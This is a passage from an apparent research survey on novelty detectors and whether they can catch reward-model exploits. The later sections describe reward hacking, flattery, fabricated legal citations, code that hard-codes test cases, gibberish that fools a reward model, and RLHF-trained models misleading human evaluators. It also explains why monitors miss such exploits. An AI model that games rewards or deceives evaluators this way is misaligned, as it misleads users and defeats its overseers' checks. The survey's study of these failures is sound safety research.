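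Another partial fix is to rescale the feature vectors. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that vector lengths vary so much in some networks that a Gaussian fits badly. Rescaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved Mahalanobis detectors across 44 models. Janiak and colleagues found that the best amount of rescaling depends on the network, and that a developer can usually choose a good amount from reference data alone. Rescaling makes the description of normal data more accurate, but it still doesn't show which direction outliers will lie in.

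### Information the network never kept

No reweighting can recover a difference that the features don't contain. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this can happen to detectors built without labels. Such a detector relies on a network trained on some surrogate task, such as recognising two altered copies of the same photo. Their theorem, which they call label blindness, makes these assumptions:

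- Each item x consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
- The surrogate task y₁ depends only on x₁.
- The label y₂, which decides which classes count as reference data, depends only on x₂.
- Training finds features z that keep everything needed for y₁ and minimise I(x; z) − β · I(z; y₁).

I(a; b) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The expression in the last assumption penalises the network for keeping information about the item and rewards it, with weight β, for information about the task. The conclusion is that

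I(x₂; z) = 0 and I(y₂; z) = 0.

If a network can do its training task without using the information that defines the labels, and compresses as much as it can, its features contain no information about the labels. The features of held-out classes then have exactly the same distribution as those of reference classes. The total variation distance between them is 0, so every novelty score built on these features has an AUROC of 0.5. Neither judging a million items together nor choosing different classes as the reference data would help.

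Real networks rarely meet these conditions, because the parts of a photo are seldom fully independent and training seldom compresses to the minimum. For partial loss of information, Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, which gives the lowest possible rate of labelling errors for a given amount of information. With four equally common labels, the error rate is at least 75% if the features contain no information about the label, and at least about 19% if they contain one of the two bits needed. The inequality limits how accurately anyone can name the class, which is harder than noticing that a class is new, so it is only a rough guide to novelty detection.

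Their experiment uses what they call adjacent OOD data. They randomly held out a quarter of the classes in each dataset as outliers and used the rest as reference data, repeating this with three splits. The outliers therefore had the same source, style and setting as the reference photos. One dataset shows faces with seven expressions, another shows 196 car models and a third shows 101 dishes. The AUROCs, in percent, were as follows:

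| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labels, softmax score | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Networks trained without labels, four detectors | 46.1–55.0 | 50.7–52.7 | 49.7–64.4 |
| Diffusion model, two scores | 54.7–55.3 | 51.6–53.8 | 52.5–52.9 |
| CLIPN, three scores | 44.2–58.7 | 65.0–81.1 | 70.9–84.9 |

On faces and cars, the detectors trained without labels performed close to chance. A network can match two copies of a portrait by the hair or the background without learning to distinguish expressions. The same kind of network did well on data far from the training set, where almost any feature reveals the difference, and fairly well on held-out CIFAR classes, whose objects look less alike. Even the classifier trained on labels did poorly on faces and cars, so the lack of labels explains only part of the failure.

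CLIPN, a variant of CLIP that compares photos with class names, is an exception. It beat the labelled classifier on cars and food, even though nobody trained it on these reference sets. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to its pretraining captions, many of which give the make and model of a car. CLIPN had therefore, in effect, seen labels for the cars. It had not seen such labels for facial expressions, because the captions don't use emotion words only for faces. Photos captioned "angry", for example, include an angry fist with no face in sight.

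The table alone can't confirm the theorem, because severe dilution would also give scores near 50. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a labelled classifier like the one Balachandran used. If it can separate the held-out classes using the network's features, then those features contain the necessary information and the novelty score doesn't use it.

Training on labels can also destroy information. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to classifiers trained on a single kind of image. If a network is trained to sort X-rays by disease, detecting that an image is an X-ray doesn't help, because every training image is one. With full compression, the network discards that information and may then fail to detect that a handwritten digit isn't an X-ray. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the same collapse geometrically, as training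 that keeps the directions separating the classes and flattens those along which images from other domains would differ.

In the experiments by Yang, Kar and colleagues, a network fine-tuned on such datasets had an FPR95 (lower is better) of 38.9% on foreign images and 61.8% on new classes of the familiar kind. A pretrained network without fine-tuning had 0.9% and 79.7%. They therefore use the pretrained features first, to reject any image farther from the reference data than 99% of the training images are, and then use the fine-tuned features to look for new classes among the rest. This fixes the detection of foreign images, but the detection of new classes still depends on the fine-tuned features, which are weak at it.

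A reward model might lose information in a similar way, since training puts no pressure on it to keep a feature that doesn't help predict people's choices, even if that feature would identify an exploit.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures share a cause. A detector built on a classifier measures whether an item's features are unusual, or whether the classifier is unsure of its label. Neither is the same as whether the item came from a different distribution. They call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed" and say it has no easy fix.

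The simplest example is a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It can separate these without learning anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for dogs are almost the same as its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detects the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where random guessing would score 0.5.

For larger networks trained on ImageNet, they divided the detector's error into parts. They trained a linear classifier on features from both reference photos and outliers, and attributed its remaining errors to indistinguishable features. To remove the error from irrelevant features, they then used the outliers to choose how many principal components (the main directions of variation) to keep when computing the Mahalanobis distance. This improved AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear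 classifier, which means irrelevant features caused most of the avoidable error there. However, the number of components that worked best for one outlier dataset made detection worse on others.

They also tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which made little difference on vision transformers and sometimes hurt performance. Ren and colleagues would expect little gain here because these transformers had already learned the ImageNet classes, so the result need not contradict Janiak and colleagues.

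Confidence scores fail for a separate reason, which is that a model can be unsure about familiar data and rightly confident about unfamiliar data. A photo with several objects can belong to the reference data and still leave a classifier unsure of the label, and confidence scores separated such photos from real outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In text, Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from other sources. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the reference pairs, confidence scores also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs drawn from image captions, which is no better than guessing. The model might well have judged those pairs correctly, since the task was the same.

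The usual remedies didn't fix the detectors in these tests. Outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most new classes, but not handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the training outliers. It also cut the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar limit. A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters or mice.

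The error that the critique describes as irreducible is so only for a given network, and strictly only for linear classifiers. A nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one can't, and a better network may supply better features. In the critique's own tests, this error fell to a little over 5% in the largest network, a version of DINOv2. A score can also measure the wrong thing and still be right most of the time, as the best detectors on EVA02-L were on the older datasets near the training distribution.

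The harder problem is that the ideal novelty score depends on an assumption about the outliers. Li and colleagues point out that this score is the probability of an item among outliers divided by its probability among reference data. In one of their examples, the reference data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the outliers follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the reference data flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC works out to 0.86. A test that flags only high values gets 0.92. But if the outliers have mean −2 instead, the one-sided test falls to 0.08, while the two-sided score stays at 0.86.

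The disadvantage of an undirected score therefore grows with the number of features. Ignoring the direction lowered AUROC by 0.06 with one feature, and by 0.42 with 768 features and a shift of 3. The critique is right that no detector built from reference data alone can be best against every outlier, but such detectors can still be useful, particularly for large shifts that nobody foresaw. A developer who already suspects that a reward model overvalues apologies has less need for such a detector and would do better to test for apologies.

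## Near and far shifts in text

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs, but text shows the same broad pattern. Standard novelty scores are good at detecting a plainly different kind of writing and poor at detecting more writing of the same kind. The size of this gap depends heavily on the score, and simply changing how a detector combines the words of a document can remove most of it.

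### Semantic shift and background shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into two kinds. Semantic features are related to the label a classifier has to predict, and background features are not. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. A semantic shift brings in new classes, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the domain or style, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews.

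They compared the confidence-based softmax score with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words):

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)).

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the reference texts so that similar writing would get a low perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

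Bayes' rule shows why the softmax score should miss background shifts. The probability of a label y is proportional to

p(semantic features | y) · p · p(y).

Background features don't depend on the label, so the middle term is the same for every y and cancels out. Perplexity depends on every token, so it changes when the background changes, but the other tokens can mask a change in the few words that decide the label.

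The results mostly fit this account. These are four of the 14 pairs of datasets:

| Reference texts | Outliers | Shift | Softmax AUROC | Perplexity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Sentences from film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
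| Full film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.671 | 0.779 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. The evidence on semantic shifts is thinner because there were only two pairs. The classifier labelled Yelp reviews correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the film-review sentences it was trained on, so there was no reason for its confidence to drop. The low detection score for softmax on Yelp reviews therefore isn't really a fault in the classifier.

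Perplexity can also fail on repetitive text. When Arora and colleagues tested it on inference problems with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, its AUROC fell to 0.196, far worse than guessing. A simple classifier that used only word counts, trained on examples with and without the added phrase, separated them perfectly. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so they lower a text's perplexity and make it appear more normal. An answer padded with stock phrases to raise its reward model score could escape detection in the same way.

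### A summariser trained on BBC articles

Those tests concerned classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied models that generate text. They fine-tuned a summariser on BBC articles, then gave it news from other publishers as near outliers, and forum posts and chat dialogues as far ones. Counts of shared word sequences supported this near–far division, so it did not depend on how well the detectors performed.

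Inside the summariser, each token has a vector of numbers called an embedding. Ren and colleagues averaged the embeddings of an article's tokens into one vector and scored it by its Mahalanobis distance from the averages for BBC articles. They did the same for the summaries. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the embeddings of BBC articles from those of general web text. The AUROCs were:

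| Outliers | Mahalanobis, article | Mahalanobis, summary | Perplexity of summary | Classifier given web text, article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.651 | 0.944 | 0.424 | 0.997 |
| Newsroom (38 publishers) | 0.799 | 0.933 | 0.665 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.800 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.851 | 0.998 |

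The article's Mahalanobis distance shows a gap similar to the one on ImageNet. Perplexity is worse than guessing on CNN/Daily Mail because it was, on average, lower there than on the BBC articles the summariser was trained on. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an article can have many good summaries, so a model may spread probability across many word choices even when the material is familiar.

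The classifier's score of 0.997 shows that the averaged embeddings contained the difference between BBC and CNN articles. The Mahalanobis distance detected this difference poorly, as with the dilution seen in images. A version of the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to web text, recovered part of the difference and reached 0.828.

However, background text doesn't help with every outlier. In a parallel test on English–French translation, the same kind of classifier scored 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, on legal texts, which shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did. On summaries, the classifier gave near and far outliers largely overlapping scores, so it could identify an article as an outlier but not show how far it was from the training data.

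The high Mahalanobis scores for summaries of CNN articles should be interpreted with caution. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries are easy to detect because they look so unlike the reference summaries. Their summariser sometimes responded to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted". A fluent exploit would not look so different from the reference summaries. Hofmann and colleagues also did not reproduce the high score when they repeated the test with the same type of summariser. They got similar figures for the article (0.690) and for perplexity (0.417), but only 0.627 for the Mahalanobis distance of the summary.

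### What averaging over tokens hides

Averaging a text's token representations can hide an anomaly before any distance is computed. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In ordinary texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In anomalous texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No token from an ordinary text is close to any token from an anomalous one, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the averages can't tell them apart.

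Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which some tokens count more than others:

1. It compares each token's embedding z with a learned vector w, called a query, by computing the dot product w·z.
2. It gives each token a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), scaled so that the weights in a text add up to 1. The setting β controls how strongly the weights favour the best-matching tokens.
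3. It adds up the weighted embeddings to get one vector for the text.
4. It pools all the tokens in the reference texts with the same query to get one reference vector.
5. It projects both vectors onto w and squares the difference. The novelty score adds up these squares over many queries.

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the two-token example, an ordinary text's tokens get weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). The reference vector is the same, so the squared difference is close to 0. In an anomalous text, both tokens have a dot product of 0 with the query, so they get equal weights and the pooled vector is (0, 0). The squared difference is then about 3.7.

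The choice of query matters because w = (1, 0) would give both kinds of text the same score. AP-OOD learns its queries from reference texts alone. Training makes the texts' squared differences small, while a second term keeps the queries from shrinking to zero. In the published version of the example, which measures similarity slightly differently, training moved the query to one of the ordinary token positions. If β is 0, every token counts equally. If there are also as many queries as embedding dimensions, the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

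Averaging over a longer text can make a shift in a few tokens much harder to detect. Suppose that 10 of an answer's 400 tokens are unusual, each shifted by one standard deviation along some feature, and that tokens vary independently. The average over all 400 tokens shifts by only half of its own standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.64. The average over the ten unusual tokens shifts by 3.2 of its standard deviations, which gives about 0.99. The second figure is an upper bound on what better pooling could achieve here, because it assumes that the detector already knows which tokens to look at.

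On the summariser, AP-OOD raised the AUROC for CNN/Daily Mail articles to 0.975, from 0.690 with the Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues' FPR95, the share of outliers wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of reference texts, fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. For Reddit stories, the AUROC rose from 0.986 to 0.999. On this task, AP-OOD nearly closed the gap between near and far shifts without training on any outliers.

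AP-OOD helped much less with translation. With English–French text from the WMT15 collection as reference data, its average FPR95 over eight outlier datasets was 75.3% using the source sentences and 70.4% using the translations. The best earlier method had an average of 77.1% on translations. Single sentences give a detector less information than whole articles, and the datasets also differ less from one another.

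Some of the translation outliers may not be outliers. Ren and colleagues had used one of the datasets, newstest2014, to measure their translator's ordinary quality, and AP-OOD accepted 94.2% of the translations from that dataset, about the same share as for the reference texts. Leaving out newstest2014 only lowers AP-OOD's average FPR95 on translations to about 67%, so doubtful labels on this one dataset don't explain the poor result.

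Perplexity's performance is especially hard to predict here. On texts about computing, it had an AUROC of 0.343 in Ren and colleagues' tests and 0.913 in those of Hofmann and colleagues, who trained their own translator. The later paper argues that perplexity works better in translation than in summarising because the source sentence leaves less freedom of wording. That may be right, but it can't explain why two translators trained on the same collection gave nearly opposite results. A developer would have to test perplexity on the model in use.

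### New topics from a familiar source

The articles in the summariser test came from different publishers, each with its own layout and phrasing. Detection is harder when the source stays the same and only the topic changes. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested both cases on the pretrained RoBERTa model without further training. When the outliers came from a different dataset, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.990 and 1.000 on all eight pairs. When they were held-out topics from the same news collection, the AUROC was 0.550. A threshold that accepted 95% of reference articles also accepted 93.9% of these outliers.

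RoBERTa's embeddings initially grouped texts by source but mixed the topics within each group. Fine-tuning the model to classify the reference topics separated them and raised the AUROC on held-out topics to 0.877, or 0.925 with nearest neighbours. But it made texts from other datasets harder to detect, and the share of inference problems accepted as ordinary newsgroup posts rose from 0% to 28.5%. Fine-tuning on labels therefore improved detection of near outliers but somewhat worsened it for far ones, much as it did with X-rays and handwritten digits.

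The film-review sentences and Yelp reviews from the earlier table show how much "near" depends on the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) used the Yelp reviews as near outliers for classifiers fine-tuned on the film reviews. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.594 with RoBERTa and 0.393 with another model, ELECTRA. The best of the paper's dozen or so detectors reached only 0.627, although perplexity from GPT-2 had scored 0.987 on the same pair. The classifiers had been trained to separate good reviews from bad ones, regardless of subject.

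*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) looked for finer differences inside larger language models, so that a chatbot built for one purpose could recognise requests outside its scope. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a layer's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as company earnings. At each layer, the method keeps the ten strongest features that aren't common in all text. It counts how often each feature in one layer appears with each feature in the next across the reference texts, then flags a text if its combinations are rare.

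With newsgroup posts as reference data, AUROCs for far outliers ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. Results for near outliers were mixed. On CLINC150, a collection of requests covering 150 specific purposes, or intents, the AUROC was 0.739 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.836 for the 9-billion-parameter one. To catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests, the detector on the smaller model would wrongly reject 83% of the legitimate ones. Shaheen and Mendelson think many different intents activate the same features because the features are too coarse to distinguish them.

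Other near tests went better. On SNIPS, a set of requests with only seven broad intents, the AUROC was 0.970 for the smaller model and 0.900 for the larger. The smaller model also did better than the larger on news topics, so greater size doesn't reliably help. The number and breadth of the reference classes seem to matter more. *OpenAutoNLU*, a 2026 toolkit for language classifiers, is an attempt to make such differences explicit. It grades held-out intents as close if they share a broad category with the reference intents, and as mid-distance if they come from another category in the same dataset.

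Some of the apparent errors were reasonable. Shaheen and Mendelson used business news as reference data and looked at the science and technology stories that their detector rated most confidently as ordinary. Many were about the profits of technology companies such as Intel. The dataset gives each story only one label, but these stories belonged to both topics, so no detector could be expected to flag them.

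### Length and spread

Detection results for text can also be misleadingly high if the outliers differ in length from the normal texts. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a score adapted from work on detecting false statements by language models. It separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but its AUROC fell to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length. Another score on the same data rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after matching, which shows that length differences can also hide a signal. The Yelp reviews in the earlier tests were longer than the film-review sentences, so length may have contributed to those results.

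Saghir used nine features to summarise how each text's representation changed from layer to layer of a small language model, then measured the distance from ordinary tweets. After matching texts for length, he found that some distance scores ranked them the wrong way round. On hate speech, the AUROC was 0.444, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples got 0.644 from the same features, so the features carried some information about the difference.

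The reversal happens because a group's average squared distance from the reference data has two parts:

average squared distance = distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre,

where both terms are squared and scaled as in the Mahalanobis distance. The centre of the hate speech was farther out than that of the ordinary tweets, which added about 0.4 to its average. But the hate speech was also more uniform, which took away about 2.1. Most of it therefore looked more typical than the ordinary tweets did. A reward exploit that a model repeats in nearly the same form could have the same effect.

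This doesn't happen with every kind of outlier. Ironic tweets gave another reversal, at 0.435, but in ten further datasets Saghir found five clear successes, five inconclusive results and no clear reversal. All his models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Artificially giving the outliers the same spread as the ordinary texts improved detection of hate speech but worsened detection of spam, which had been easier to detect partly because it was more varied.

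### Tests that change the answer

In nearly all these experiments, the outliers differ in topic, source or intent. A subtle exploit may differ in none of these.

One older test used changes nearly this small. Arora and colleagues took film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. The edited reviews kept the film, the writer's style and most of the words. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 and the softmax score 0.637. Even a word-count classifier trained on examples of both kinds reached only 0.775. But an edited review is still a good review, just with the opposite opinion, so the test measures how well the scores detect small changes of wording, not a loss of quality.

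*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on seven sets of failures. Three of the sets keep the training prompts and change only the responses, which show extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, or scheming. Across all seven sets, a safety classifier caught 39% of the failures at a threshold chosen to give few false alarms. Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%.

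Novelty scores gave a modest gain on these real failures, but the benchmark's failures are deliberately unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues checked that the behaviour in each set was almost absent from the training data. Exploits that the reference model already produces occasionally, such as flattery, would be less unusual. To test a novelty detector on them, researchers would need good and exploiting answers to the same prompts, matched for length, topic and tone.

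## What makes a reward exploit subtle

A subtle exploit closely resembles an ordinary good answer to the same prompt, but resemblance can be measured in several ways. An exploit that fools a reader may still get a high score from a novelty detector, and one that a reader would find absurd may get a low score.

### Four senses of closeness

An answer can be close to ordinary good answers in four senses:

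1. It is close in wording if it shares most of its words, and their order, with a good answer.
2. It is close in a model's internal representation if the vector that the model computes for it lies near the vectors for good answers. This depends on the model, the layer and the measure of distance.
3. It is likely under the reference model if that model gives it about as high a probability as its own typical answers.
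4. It is convincing to a human judge if a person accepts it as good. This depends on the judge's expertise, the time available and what the judge can look up.

Novelty detectors measure internal representation or likelihood, while human reviewers go by whether an answer convinces them.

An exploit that changes a single word can be subtle in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a 200-token legal answer correctly says that the landlord must prove a claim, and an exploit changes "landlord" to "tenant". The reference model might give the right word a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.02, a difference of 3.8 nats. Averaged over 200 tokens, this difference raises the answer's perplexity by only about 2%. A lawyer would probably notice the error at once, but a tenant might not.

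False answers can also be close to true ones in a model's representation. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) scored answers by how similar their embeddings were to those of the source documents they should have used. The test set paired correct answers with plausible false ones written by ChatGPT. Catching about two thirds of the false answers with this score would mean wrongly flagging an estimated 78% of the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the answers, caught the same share of false answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct ones.

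Sinha's test shows only that similarity to a source misses the difference, not that embeddings can't access it, as Sinha concludes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on a language model's hidden states to recognise invented names, dates and citations. On Llama-3.3-70B it reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. The classifier also did much better than perplexity, so an invented name can be fairly likely under a model and still be detectable from the model's hidden states. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, and a novelty score without labels might not detect the same names.

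### Unusual answers and exploiting answers

Whether an answer is unusual and whether it exploits the reward are separate questions:

| | Sound | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Near | A standard, correct explanation | A legal answer that cites an invented case |
| Far | A correct proof by an unexpected method | Gibberish that a reward model scores highly |

Of the two exploits, the gibberish and the invented case, a perfect novelty detector would flag only the gibberish. It would also flag the original proof, which is not an exploit.

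*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of gibberish that earns high reward. A language model was trained to attack a reward model. The attacker wrote ordinary text, a fixed rule replaced each token with an unrelated one, and the reward model scored the result. Reinforcement learning then made the attacker produce high-scoring gibberish more often. The target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and the gibberish 43.8. All 800 samples of gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

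Strings of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5, so text can be very unusual without exploiting the reward. Unlike ordinary training, the attack had no penalty for drift, and its replacement rule could produce text that a language model would almost never write. The attack therefore shows that exploits exist far from the training distribution, but not that ordinary training would find them.

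Gibberish that scores far outside the normal range should be easy to catch. The reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the features in its last layer, so such a score means that those features are unusual in at least one direction. A subtle exploit, however, only has to score a little higher than the other answers to the same prompt.

### Seven test cases

The following entries are judgements, not measurements. Those for internal representation assume a detector that averages over the whole answer.

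| Exploit | Wording | Internal representation | Likelihood under the reference model | Human judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring gibberish | Far | Far | Extremely low | Rejects it at once |
| Padding | Near, but longer | Usually near | Ordinary or high per token | May find it thorough |
| Needless caution | Near if added to an answer, far if it replaces one | Depends on how much it replaces | Ordinary | May find it responsible |
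| Flattery | Near | Usually near | Ordinary | Often likes it in small doses |
| Fabricated citation | Near | Near on average, perhaps unusual at a few tokens | Slightly low at the citation | Accepts it unless they look it up |
| Argument with one false step | Very near | Near | Slightly low at the false step | Depends on expertise and time |
| Code that hard-codes the tested cases | Far from a real solution | Unclear | Usually low | Sees it in the code but not in the test results |

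A likelihood-based detector could rate a padded answer as more or less ordinary than the original, depending on whether the detector divides log-probability by length. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/5, and an exploit adds 100 stock tokens, each with a probability of 1/2. The perplexity falls from 5 to about 3.7, so the padded answer looks more normal per token. But its total log-probability also falls, from −322 to −391 nats, so the answer as a whole is less likely.

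Flattery is near the training distribution partly because ordinary answers already contain it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. On one benchmark, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time by default, 54.8% when told to put accuracy first, and 89.5% when told to flatter heavily. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the model's accuracy was 59.6% by default and 81.9% with the accuracy instructions.

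In two studies with about 400 people, users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. A sound answer can thus win less approval than a worse one. However, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often users changed their opinions.

People notice heavy flattery, so flattery is most likely to pass as a good answer when there is only a little of it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated responses as more sycophantic at each higher level of flattery. In most conditions, the responses seemed warmest when they affirmed the user but kept some balance, and less warm when the flattery became excessive. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports 6% to 9% more trust in a sycophantic model than in a non-sycophantic one.

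For code, closeness depends on what the judge sees. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026), a collection of recorded exploits, gives the example of a program that should sort documents into clusters. The exploit contains the expected cluster numbers for the known test documents but no clustering method. Anyone who reads the code can see this, but a developer who sees only the passing tests can't tell it from a real solution.

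### What a matched pair holds fixed

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, a paper on editing reward models to make them harder to exploit, built a set of 1,203 matched pairs called RewardHackBench, in which the two answers should differ in little except the exploit. Each pair has a prompt, a sound answer (called "gold") and a flawed one (called "hacked"). The pairs fall into five groups:

| Group | Pairs | What is wrong with the hacked answer |
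|---|---|---|
| Surface-form mimicry | 284 | It adds invented cases, legal jargon or citations that don't support the point |
| Broken reasoning | 200 | It omits part of a legal test or reverses the burden of proof |
| Sycophantic hacking | 300 | It favours the user's side, gives disclaimers instead of an answer or drops justified caveats |
| Off-topic hacking | 226 | It answers a different prompt well |
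| Style over substance | 193 | Its polished writing hides errors or a failure to follow the instruction |

The first three groups cover law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and gold answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision, checking that tone and level of detail also matched. On average, the hacked answers have 1.01 times as many words as the gold ones.

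The last two groups come from an older dataset, LLMBar, and Liu, Bo and colleagues report no length ratios for them. An off-topic answer changes the subject, so a novelty detector might catch it for reasons that wouldn't help it catch a subtler flaw.

Matching by word count also leaves some differences in token count, because legal citations contain many numbers and abbreviations, which language models split into many tokens. In the 18 pairs reserved for training, answers with invented cases averaged 44 tokens longer than the gold answers by one reward model's count, and only one pair matched to within five tokens. A detector could score well on such pairs by responding to length.

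The sample pair that Liu, Bo and colleagues print is also less controlled than the design suggests. In it, a tenant with mould and unreliable heating faces eviction and asks about defences and procedural steps. The hacked answer cites *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, supposedly a Pennsylvania decision, alongside a California statute. It also leaves out most of the gold answer's procedural advice, including filing a court response on time and attending hearings, so a judge could prefer the gold answer without noticing the citation problem.

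Some hacked answers score low, so they don't meet the definition of a reward exploit. Across eight reward models, the gold answer scored higher than the hacked one in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Reversing the burden of proof almost never worked, and never did on six of the models. Dropping justified caveats worked much better, and on one model the gold answer scored higher in only 21% of those pairs. On seven of the eight models, dropping caveats succeeded more often than replacing the answer with disclaimers. Needless caution may therefore be a less effective exploit than needless confidence, at least for legal questions and these models.

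RewardHackBench shows that exploits near the training distribution can exist and that reward models sometimes prefer them. It doesn't show how often optimisation produces them, because people and GPT-5-mini designed the legal exploits.

### Wrong answers that people approve

The best-known evidence that exploits can deceive people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people who check code tend to write only a few simple tests.

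Paid evaluators then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read carefully in three minutes.

Training barely improved correctness but made errors harder to spot. The share of wrong answers to questions that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

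The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more relevant and the model's arguments were more consistent. Some of these arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full tests. The earlier model's wrong program passed 58.3%, but it often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

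Later work casts doubt on whether this training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded right.

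Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering setups with a newer model, complete passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, instead of stagnating. When they reintroduced the missing-information problems and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. Missing information therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that its code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

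*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that such cuts are common in training software. They withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. That is a reasonable model of hurried supervision, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about training with better-informed rewards. The human results still show that polished wrong answers can fool people with limited time.

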